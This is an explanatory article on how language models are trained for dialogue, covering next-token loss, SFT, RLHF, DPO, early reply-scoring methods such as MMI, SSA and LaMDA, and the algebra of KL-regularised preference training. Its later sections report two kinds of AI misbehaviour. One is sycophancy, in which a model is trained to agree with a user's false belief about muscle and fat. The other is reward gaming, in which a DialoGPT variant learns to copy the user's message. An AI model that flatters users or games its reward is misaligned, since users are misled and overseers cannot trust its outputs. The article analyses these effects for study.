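# Language models optimised for dialogue: how the training objective changes and what risks follow

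## What a language model is and how it is made to converse

A language model is a machine learning system that computes how probable a piece of text is, based on the large body of text it learned from. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The first phase of training teaches a model to continue text of any kind, so it does not hold conversations by default. Developers then train it further to write suitable replies to whatever a person types, and companies usually present the result to the public as something to talk to.

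### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

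Multiplying such probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. For a sequence $w$ of $T$ tokens, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, write:

$$p(w) = p(w_1)\cdot p(w_2 \mid w_1)\cdots p(w_T \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{T-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. In the textbook example, the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all", so the probability of the two words together is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

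In training, real text serves as the answer key. At each position, the training program takes the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss, and the average over a text is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats this across the corpus. This phase is called pre-training, and a model with no other training is a base model.

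A model needs a good deal of knowledge to reach a low loss. Jurafsky and Martin point out that it has to learn some arithmetic to complete "The square root of 4 is", and some literary history to say who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. In the same way, a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" can learn to associate professors with men. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the corpus. It reflects truth only as far as the corpus is true, and it does not measure whether the text meets a reader's needs.

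To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with a new distribution computed from the longer text. Always taking the most probable token often works poorly, as Weidinger and colleagues note, so most systems choose partly at random, favouring likely tokens. The same prompt can therefore produce many different continuations.

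### What a base model does with a chat message

In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted a base model of about seven billion parameters with the insult "You are stupid, I do not like you anymore!!!!" The model continued, "Fantastic new track, from new album by Terror Six!" and went on to describe the group as a New Zealand band with a long list of releases.

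Nothing has gone wrong here by the standard of next-token prediction. An angry line with four exclamation marks could be a song title, a lyric or the start of a comment thread, and the base model has no indication that the line is addressed to anyone. It produced one kind of page where such a line might appear. Much of these models' training data comes from web pages. Two web crawls supplied roughly two thirds of the 1.26 trillion training tokens for Amber, another open model in the same study.

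The researchers also gave the insult to a version that they had trained a little further on dialogues. It answered, "Thank you for the compliment!", and went on about how pleased it was that its work was going well. This is a polite, first-person reply, but its content is absurd. So a model can learn to sound like a conversational partner well before its replies fit what the other person wrote. The extra training was only one pass over a tenth of a dialogue dataset, and it barely changed the model's score on a test of school science questions (from 47.3% to 49.4% for the final checkpoint). A single pair of sampled outputs is an illustration and does not show how often a base model would respond as it did here.

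Much larger base models behave in a similar way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output began with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a further-trained version of the same base model, responded to the words as a question. It named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

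### What counts as an appropriate reply

In an appendix of definitions, Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, write that language models typically aim to mirror their training data, but that developers can also optimise a model for dialogue "by predicting utterances that are most appropriate to maintain a conversation". They define a conversational agent as a system that produces only language and is optimised to engage a person directly in dialogue, and they treat the risks of such agents as a separate area.

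An "appropriate" reply is hard to define. A next-token prediction can be checked against the token that actually came next, but a reply has no single correct answer to check it against. Lambert gives two possible answers to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells the person to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The warm one calls the situation stressful and the reaction normal, then recommends one practice run and some rest. The practical advice is nearly the same, so neither answer can be judged better on accuracy. Somebody has to choose, and training then pushes the model towards that choice in a very large number of other conversations.

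"To maintain a conversation" is also an odd goal if taken literally, because a false or flattering reply can keep a conversation going, and sometimes it is better for the person if the conversation ends. Developers have generally aimed at something broader. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) wanted an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". They acknowledged that these criteria are partly subjective, and made whoever deploys the system responsible for defining them.

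In practice, much of the definition ends up in instructions to the people who compare replies. In one set, on a page jareddk posted as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, people are asked to treat the AI "like a friend or an expert", pick the more helpful and honest of two responses, and bear in mind that the AI may make things up. The suggested tasks range from fixing a bug in JavaScript to comforting a parent whose daughter has left for college. A few months after Askell and colleagues' paper, another Anthropic project produced *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which does not focus explicitly on honesty, on the grounds that techniques other than pure human feedback may serve it better.

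### Three ways to get conversation from a predictor

The easiest method is to change the text given to the model and leave the model itself unchanged. If the text reads "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:", then "Charles" becomes a likely next token, and "Darwin" a likely one after that. Askell and colleagues extended this idea with a prompt of fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words long, between various people and an AI assistant. The user's message goes at the end under the label "Human:", and the model continues from the label "Assistant:". The software stops the model when it produces "Human:" again, because the model would otherwise write the user's next message too. Without the prompt, their models were unlikely to keep to the format of a dialogue.

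The prompt also sets the assistant's manner. Its opening lines describe the AI as "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable", and the sample conversations show these traits. When asked whether salt in the pasta water matters, the assistant admits that it isn't sure and proposes a taste test. It quotes a Yeats poem and adds that it may have misremembered it. In the longest emotional exchange, it helps someone work through their discomfort with a friend's parenting, mostly by asking questions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, stress that a model prompted in this way is still a predictor. The prompt conditions it, in the sense of probability theory, so that the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, and its effect lasts only as long as it is there.

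The next method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), does change the parameters. Developers continue the original training on example dialogues, with the same next-token loss, usually counted only on the tokens of the replies. The model learns to imitate whoever wrote those replies, which is often an older chat model. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) released a public dataset for this purpose, and a version of it was used to train the model that mistook an insult for a compliment. However, about three quarters of the tokens in that model's data came from SlimOrca and ShareGPT, which both consist largely of replies by OpenAI's earlier models.

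The example replies used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) vary in quality, as *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, and a model trained only on examples often fails to capture finer preferences. SFT also scores the model one token at a time against a single example reply, even when a quite different reply would be as good or better.

The remaining method gives a score to the whole reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each reply a numerical score. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a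 reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. According to Lambert, preference training differs from SFT in that it teaches the model what a better response looks like, and which kinds to avoid, without prescribing one response to copy.

The score only approximates what people want, so a model can learn to write replies that score well for unintended reasons, such as their length. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's distribution of replies moves away from that of the model it started from. How much the score can change that distribution depends on the size of the penalty.

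### The chat template

A chat model is a language model that has undergone SFT or preference training on dialogues. Its input follows a fixed layout, called a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark the user's and the assistant's turns. In the template that She and colleagues used, one pair of markers encloses the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, and another pair encloses each message from the user. The model's reply follows the closing marker of the user's message. When a person asks for the capital of France, the model receives a longer document than the question the person sees. That document may begin, as in Jurafsky and Martin's example, with a statement that the model is a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. The model writes the turns of a character called the Assistant, which Marks and colleagues distinguish from the model, much as a character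 in a story is distinct from its author.

Special tokens have entries in the vocabulary but rarely occur in ordinary text, so a base model may have learned little or nothing about them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, gave chat-formatted prompts to Qwen3-1.7B-Base and got gibberish. They conclude that the chat format is a product of post-training, which is all the training after pre-training on the large corpus. They tested one small model, and a base model whose corpus already included chat-formatted text might well respond coherently. Labels such as "Human:" and "Assistant:" avoid the problem because they are ordinary words, laid out as in a script or an interview.

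The chat template matters when comparing a model before and after it learned to converse. To get usable text from the base model, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had to drop the template and put a plain instruction to answer the question before each prompt, while the chat version received the template. As they acknowledge, some of the difference between the two sets of outputs may therefore come from the format rather than the training.

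### A typical pipeline in 2025–2026

Developers now combine these methods, and Lambert sorts current post-training into three kinds of optimisation. SFT usually comes first and trains the model to predict each next token in example replies, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. Preference training, by RLHF, DPO or a similar method, then rewards replies that a judge would pick over the alternatives. The judge may be a person, a reward model trained on people's choices or, increasingly, another language model. Lambert regards this stage as largely about style and hard-to-quantify preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives credit for answers that pass a check, such as a mathematical result that matches the known solution or a program that passes its tests. In practice, developers repeat and mix these stages, and some add distillation, in which the model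 learns from a stronger one.

Much of the recent effort has gone into the last stage, but it helps little with replying to the parent whose daughter has left for college, because no program can check whether such a reply is good. For this kind of conversation, most of the standard still comes from the example replies and the judges' preferences.

Training a model to maximise a score for its replies, rather than to predict text, raises two questions. The first is what changes in the outputs besides the tone, and how much of what the base model could write the chat model still writes. The second is how the model affects the people who use it. Jurafsky and Martin describe ELIZA, a 1960s program that simulated a psychotherapist using hand-written rules. People became so involved with it that some asked its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, to leave the room while they typed. Nobody had optimised ELIZA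 against anyone's preferences, so some of the effect on people must come from the conversational form alone, but it remains an open question how much optimisation adds.

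## Early methods of scoring replies for conversational fit

Before RLHF, most researchers who built open-ended chatbots trained a model to predict the next line of a conversation, then looked for a better way to choose among its possible replies. They did this because a probable reply is not always a good one, a problem that remains even though newer methods have replaced theirs.

### Why the most probable reply is often a dull one

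Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a neural network on film subtitles. The network computed the probability of a reply given the message, and the software searched for the most probable reply. For "How old are you?" the top reply was "I don't know," while "Twenty-five" ranked much lower. "What are you doing?" and "what is your name" also produced "I don't know." Four stock lines, including "Oh my god", made up 32% of all the replies.

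Only 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know", so the network was using the line more often than people do. People give many different answers to a question about their age, so each answer gets a small share of the probability. "I don't know" fits almost any question in the same few words, so a search for the single most probable reply tends to return it. Drawing replies at random from the model's distribution would produce bland lines less often. Li and colleagues knew this, but preferred to find a proper objective rather than add noise to an inadequate one.

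### Scoring replies by mutual information

Their objective was maximum mutual information (MMI), which they took from speech recognition. It compares how likely the message and reply are to occur together with how likely that would be if they were unrelated. Since $p(S,T) = p(T \mid S)\,p(S)$,

$$\log\frac{p(S,T)}{p(S)\,p(T)} = \log p(T \mid S) - \log p(T)$$

A reply scores well if the message makes it much more likely than it usually is. Li and colleagues added a weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, to control the penalty on generic replies:

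$$\text{score}(T) = \log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

In an invented example with $\lambda = 0.5$ and natural logarithms, a bland reply has $p(T \mid S) = 0.05$ and $p(T) = 0.04$, so it scores −3.00 + 1.61 = −1.39. A specific reply has $p(T \mid S) = 0.02$ and $p(T) = 0.0001$, so it scores higher, at −3.91 + 4.61 = +0.69, although the network assigns it less than half the probability of the bland one. Given the message, the bland reply is 1.25 times as likely as usual and the specific one is 200 times as likely. The bland reply would score higher for any $\lambda$ from 0 to about 0.15.

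The second form follows from Bayes' theorem, by which $\log p(T) = \log p(T \mid S) + \log p(S) - \log p(S \mid T)$. Substituting this into the score gives

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(T \mid S) + \lambda \log p(S \mid T) - \lambda \log p(S)$$

The last term is the same for every candidate reply, so it can be dropped, which leaves

$$\text{score}(T) = (1-\lambda)\log p(T \mid S) + \lambda \log p(S \mid T)$$

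A second network, trained to predict the message $S$ from the reply $T$, supplies $p(S \mid T)$. Thousands of messages could have led to "I don't know", so the network gives each one a low probability.

The first form subtracts $\log p(T)$, which penalises fluent sentences as well as generic ones, so it sometimes picked ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words. The second form needs a finished reply before it can compute $p(S \mid T)$, so the software first used the ordinary network to generate a long list of candidates and then reordered it.

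In both cases the researchers trained the networks in the usual way and applied MMI only when choosing a reply, so it reweighted the candidates without changing the predictor.

### What the reweighting achieved

Li and colleagues tested the method on 23 million conversation snippets from Twitter and on a subtitle collection of 60 to 70 million lines. Their main measure was BLEU, which scores a reply by how much its wording overlaps with replies people wrote. On Twitter, the second form raised BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22 and more than doubled the variety of word pairs. With the subtitle-trained network, the first form raised BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74, while the second raised it only to 1.44. The second form probably gained less because nearly all the candidate replies were bland, so reordering them could do little.

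The human ratings are harder to interpret. Five judges compared each pair of replies for 1,000 Twitter messages and favoured the MMI replies over the ordinary ones by an average of 0.11. However, the judges were told to prefer specific replies over generic ones, and MMI selects for specific replies. In a separate test without that instruction, the MMI replies averaged 3.84 out of 5 for overall quality, but the judges did not score the ordinary replies on that scale.

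A specific reply can also fail to answer the question. When a Twitter user asked how long it takes to learn a drill, the ordinary network replied "I don't even know." and the MMI model replied "Like 2 weeks ago!!", which is livelier but gives a past date instead of a duration.

Other researchers soon doubted that the choice of objective fully explained dull replies. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (Jiang and de Rijke, 2018) reviewed other explanations, such as the message having little influence on the later words of a reply. It also noted that MMI could take a lot of computation, since it could require a second network and a search that tracked 200 partial replies at once. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (Zhang, Galley and colleagues, 2018) moved mutual information into training so that the network would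 learn to produce informative replies. Judges found the best version of this method more informative than MMI in 51.6% of comparisons, a small gain given the added complexity.

### Asking people which reply fits

Larger models trained on far more conversation did more to solve the problem. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) continued the next-token training of GPT-2, an OpenAI base model, on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. They removed offensive text and the blandest replies from the data and kept MMI as an optional last step that reordered 16 sampled replies.

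DialoGPT's developers measured fit by asking judges which of two replies was "more relevant and appropriate to the immediately preceding turn". They asked similar questions about informativeness and human-likeness. Three judges compared each pair of replies, for 2,000 messages. With MMI, DialoGPT's replies beat replies by real Reddit users on relevance, by 48% to 43%, with the rest neutral. The judges also chose them as more likely to be human, by 50% to 46%. The researchers suspected that many of the real replies were erratic or relied on memes that the judges did not know. One judge objected that "I was today years old when I realized this" did not sound human. The judges were outsiders to the conversation, and outsiders may well prefer a typical reply to one written for a particular community.

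Zhang and colleagues also tried using $p(S \mid T)$ as a reward in reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily, but the model learned to repeat the user's message, because a copy makes the message easiest to guess. The same score had been useful for choosing among replies from a fixed model, but it failed when training could change the model to raise the score. The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to limit this danger.

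Google's Meena chatbot did not use MMI. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations using only the next-token loss. To reply, Meena sampled 20 candidates at random and kept the most probable. For "Why do you like the ocean?", a conventional search for the most probable reply gave lines such as "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." The random samples mentioned snorkelling, the smell of the beach and a degree in marine biology, which the model had made up. With a good enough predictor, the random sampling that Li and colleagues had passed over produced varied replies without a new objective.

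Meena's developers scored conversational fit with two yes-or-no questions, whether a reply was sensible and whether it was specific. A sensible reply is completely reasonable in context, and judges were to answer no if anything seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. A sensible reply is also specific if it relates closely to what the other person said. If someone says "I love tennis", then "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, while a reply about Roger Federer is both. The second question matters because a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" was rated sensible 70% of the time, compared with 62% for DialoGPT.

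The average of the two percentages is called SSA. Judges answered the questions for replies to 1,477 fixed contexts of one to three turns, and for replies in free conversations of 14 to 28 turns. In the free conversations, people scored 86%, the full version of Meena 79%, the version without extra filtering 72%, and DialoGPT 48%, though the Google team had to write its own software to choose DialoGPT's replies. Much of Meena's gain from 72% to 79% came from a rule that removed repetitive candidate replies, so the scores measure the whole system, not only the predictor.

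Across versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average next-token loss, so Meena's perplexity of 10.2 means that it was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers concluded that better prediction alone might bring a chatbot to human level on SSA. But all these versions learned from the same social media conversations and chose their replies in the same way. The correlation is good evidence that a better predictor of social media chat writes more sensible and specific chat, but not that lower perplexity on another corpus would have the same effect, or that it would make replies safer or more truthful.

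### Adding safety and sources

Google's next system, LaMDA, tested how far prediction alone could go. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, trained base models with up to 137 billion parameters on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web text, and widened the definition of a good reply to cover three areas:

- **Quality** combined sensibleness and specificity with interestingness, meaning that a reply was likely to catch someone's attention or was witty, unexpected or insightful. At least three of five judges had to agree on each label.
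- **Safety** meant breaking none of a list of rules against harm, unfair bias and misinformation, in the view of at least two of three judges. The rules also covered medical and financial advice.
- **Groundedness** was the share of replies making claims about the world whose claims an authoritative source supported, by a majority of three judges.

The team then trained the model to predict the judges' labels as well as to write replies. When LaMDA answered a message, it produced several candidates, discarded those with a poor predicted safety rating, and ranked the rest by

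$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

The score is three times the probability that a reply is sensible, plus the probabilities that it is specific and that it is interesting. In an invented example, a bland reply with probabilities of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.05 scores 3.09. A livelier reply with 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30 scores 3.65, so it is chosen even though it is more likely to be nonsense.

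To improve groundedness, LaMDA's developers trained the model to search for information. In one conversation, its first draft included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, whose career was over before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, LaMDA replaced the claim with a sourced remark about her background in Japanese flower arrangement.

| Percentage of replies | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded |
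|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 2 billion parameters | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 |
| Base model, 137 billion | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 |
| With quality and safety tuning, 137 billion | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 |
| Full LaMDA, 137 billion | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 |

Making the base model nearly seventy times larger raised safety by about three points. Tuning the large model on data less than 0.001% the size of the original corpus raised it by almost seven points. Thoppilan and colleagues explain that a model trained only to predict a corpus will reproduce its unsafe text along with the rest.

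The quality and safety tuning combined two changes. The team filtered and ranked candidate replies, and also used the predicted labels to select 800,000 good turns of dialogue and trained the model further on them. The published scores do not separate the effect of choosing better replies from the effect of the further training. RLHF later replaced this arrangement in most chat models.

### Changing the data or changing the objective

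In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 135 million parameters only on transcripts of children talking with their caregivers, about 10 million words. One test presented something a caregiver had said and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the child's real answer than to a random line from a child. The dialogue-only model scored 64.3%, compared with 58.1% for a model trained on a broader mix of text and 50% for guessing. On a standard grammar test, the dialogue-only model did worse, scoring 56% compared with 72% for the other model.

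The researchers then changed the objective. DPO on pairs of real and random answers raised the dialogue score to 68.4%, but only to 64.9% when a larger language model wrote the preferred answers. They also tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF, with four different rewards, such as word overlap with the larger model's answer or a mark out of five from another language model. All four versions scored between 60.6% and 63.7%, below the model they started from. Neither DPO nor PPO improved grammar.

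A new objective helped most when its training examples closely matched the test. The successful DPO run was trained on the same kind of pairs as the test used, while the PPO rewards relied on other language models' output to determine what counted as a good childlike answer. The pilot study used a very small model, did not search thoroughly for training settings and had some unstable PPO runs, so it is weak evidence against PPO in general.

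### What ratings of short chats can establish

Ratings by paid judges are good for comparing systems on the same narrow task. When Adiwardana and colleagues repeated their evaluation of one model seven times with fresh replies, its Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) typically varied by one or two points, so the gap between DialoGPT and Meena is far too large to be noise.

Single judgements are much less reliable than averages. Meena's judges agreed with each other 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity, or 0.42 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote gives a stable average but hides who disagreed and why. Thoppilan and colleagues did not examine patterns of disagreement among their crowdworkers, though they note that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented and that their safety rules reflect an American context.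 The human scores are also an easy benchmark, because the people who wrote the comparison replies had little training and no incentive to write well.

Short tests miss problems that build up over time. In about a third of the free conversations with the simpler version of Meena, the chatbot repeated itself towards the end. When one person wrote that they were sad because they thought it was lying, it answered, "I'd love to go to Japan, too." A test with at most three turns could not have revealed this, and even 28 turns cannot show what happens over weeks of use. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that their safety ratings do not capture delayed harms such as dependency, for which they cite Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA.

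These ratings also don't measure what draws people to a chatbot. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot designed for long-term engagement, scored only 31% on SSA, though the test probably used a limited version of it. Volunteers who talked to it still reported that its replies showed empathy and personality. A low score for fit is therefore poor evidence about whether people will become attached to a system.

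## What the mathematics of preference training predicts

Li and colleagues reweighted the output of a fixed model by ranking candidate replies by mutual information. Preference training builds a similar reweighting into the model itself. Under ideal conditions, each reply's new probability is its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With this formula, we can predict which kinds of reply should become more common, which should vanish, and when a model should become more likely to agree with its user.

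### What imitation alone does

For a prompt $x$ and an example reply $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability distribution over text, which reinforcement learning researchers call its policy. Reducing this loss lowers the probability of any kind of text that the examples lack.

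Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, calculated how far this can go in a deliberately simple setting. The model's output is a mixture of an old behaviour, with share $w$, and a new one, with share $1-w$. If the two never overlap and the training data contain only the new behaviour, the loss includes the term

$$\log\frac{1}{1-w}$$

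The term is 0.69 when the old behaviour has half the probability, 0.11 when it has a tenth, and zero only when it has none. Training to the optimum therefore removes the old behaviour completely, even if the model could reproduce it perfectly. Mixing some old data into the training set prevents this, and the old behaviour then settles at its share of the training data.

For a chat model, the old behaviour would be continuing a message as if it came from a web page, and the new behaviour would be answering it. The result suggests that SFT on dialogues alone should eliminate the old behaviour, at least after a chat template. It applies less clearly to other contexts, because a real language model conditions on its input and may still continue a web page if given one.

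### Turning comparisons into scores

Preference training needs a score for each whole reply, but people usually provide only comparisons. Most developers connect the two with a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each reply a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

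Equal scores correspond to an even split, a lead of one point to a 73% preference, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. To train a reward model, developers minimise $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the comparisons they have collected. Adding the same constant to every score leaves this loss unchanged, so only the differences between scores have meaning.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) includes a test prompt that asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that the user thinks the answer is yes. The correct answer is no. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the base model agrees with the user with probability 0.3, corrects the user with probability 0.5 and produces irrelevant text, such as a gym advertisement, with probability 0.2. Suppose also that the reward model scores these replies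 2, 1 and −1. These scores would fit labellers who prefer agreement to correction 73% of the time and nearly always prefer either to irrelevant text.

### Reward minus a penalty

RLHF looks for the distribution that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

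The first term is the average reward, and the second is the KL penalty, which is zero if the model has not changed. A larger optimisation pressure $\beta$ makes the penalty weaker relative to the reward. In practice $\pi_{\text{base}}$ has usually been through SFT already, but this does not change the algebra.

At $\beta = 1$, a model that always agreed about the muscle would earn a reward of 2 and pay a penalty of $\log(1/0.3) = 1.20$, for a net 0.80. That is worse than leaving the model alone, which earns 0.90 on average and pays nothing. The best distribution lies somewhere in between, and its exact form is

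$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The proof takes two steps. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of $\pi^*$:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \log Z(x)\right]$$

Putting this into the objective makes $\pi_{\text{base}}$ cancel, and leaves

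$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Changing $\pi$ affects only the second part. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is maximised only at $\pi = \pi^*$. In the example, the maximum at $\beta = 1$ is 1.29.

Korbak and colleagues (2022) read this result as Bayesian updating, in which a posterior is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. The base model supplies the prior, $e^{\beta r}$ takes the place of the likelihood, and the tuned model is the posterior. As in Bayes' theorem, a reply with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, so the reward can only promote replies the base model could already write. The analogy is limited because the likelihood in ordinary Bayesian inference comes from evidence about the world, whereas a reward model's score is evidence only about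 what labellers like.

### The muscle example worked through

At $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by $e^2 = 7.39$, $e = 2.72$ and $e^{-1} = 0.37$. The products are 2.22, 1.36 and 0.07, and dividing each by their sum gives the new probabilities.

| Kind of reply | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the false belief | 2 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
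| Corrects it | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Rambles | −1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00008 |

Rambling falls from one reply in five to one in fifty, then to about one in 13,000. Developers want this because it turns a text predictor into something that reliably answers.

By the same arithmetic, training magnifies the labellers' mild preference for agreement. At $\beta = 1$ the odds of agreement over correction grow by a factor of 2.72, which equals the labellers' own odds of 73 to 27. At $\beta = 3$ they grow by a factor of 20, as they would at $\beta = 1$ if 95% of labellers preferred agreement. A model can therefore come to agree in nearly all its replies even if only a moderate majority of labellers preferred agreement.

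The replies also become less varied as $\beta$ rises. If a user asked the question twice in separate chats, both replies would be of the same kind 38% of the time with the base model, 51% at $\beta = 1$ and 86% at $\beta = 3$.

Agreement rises under the formula only because the labellers prefer it. If they preferred correction instead, with 2 for correction and 1 for agreement, agreement would fall from 0.30 to 0.18 at $\beta = 1$.

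### DPO and best-of-N

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same target without a reward model. It starts from the rearranged formula above, in which the reward is a log-ratio between the tuned model and the base model, plus a term in $Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. That is convenient, because nobody could compute a sum over every possible reply. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the loss is

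$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the implied preference is 50%. At the optimum for the muscle example with $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio for agreement is $\log(0.607/0.3) = 0.71$ and the log-ratio for correction is $\log(0.372/0.5) = -0.29$. The difference is 1, which implies a preference of 73%, matching the labellers' preference.

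Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, state the general result that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum given unlimited data from labellers who fit the Bradley–Terry model. In real datasets, a pair of replies may have only one label. The loss on that pair then keeps falling as the gap between the two replies widens, with no minimum at the labellers' true rate of preference.

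Best-of-N sampling, like LaMDA's ranking of candidates, returns the highest-scoring of $N$ replies without changing the model's parameters. With four draws in the muscle example, the probability that no reply agrees with the user is $0.7^4 = 0.24$, so the user gets agreement with probability 0.76, which is between the values at $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 3$. The user gets a rambling reply only if all four ramble.

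Shapira and colleagues show that, if no two replies tie, best-of-N multiplies each reply's probability by exactly $N\,U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the base model's replies that score no higher, so no reply can become more than $N$ times as likely. The method also uses only the order of the scores. If agreement scored 1.01 rather than 2, best-of-4 would still return it 76% of the time, whereas the exponential formula at $\beta = 1$ would raise its probability only to about 37%. As an approximation to RLHF, best-of-N predicts the direction of a change well but its size less reliably.

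### Why the optimum itself can be narrow

*KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on one or a few of the good answers, is built into the training objective. If the target distribution is narrow, a narrow model is a sign that training has worked, and better optimisation will not restore variety.

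The formula makes it clear when this happens. For any two replies to the same prompt,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \beta\,\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

If two replies start out equally likely, the lower-scoring one keeps at least a tenth of their combined probability only if their scores differ by at most $\log 9/\beta$. This limit is 2.2 points at $\beta = 1$ and 0.22 points at $\beta = 10$. A reward model's scores for two good replies could easily differ by 0.22 points.

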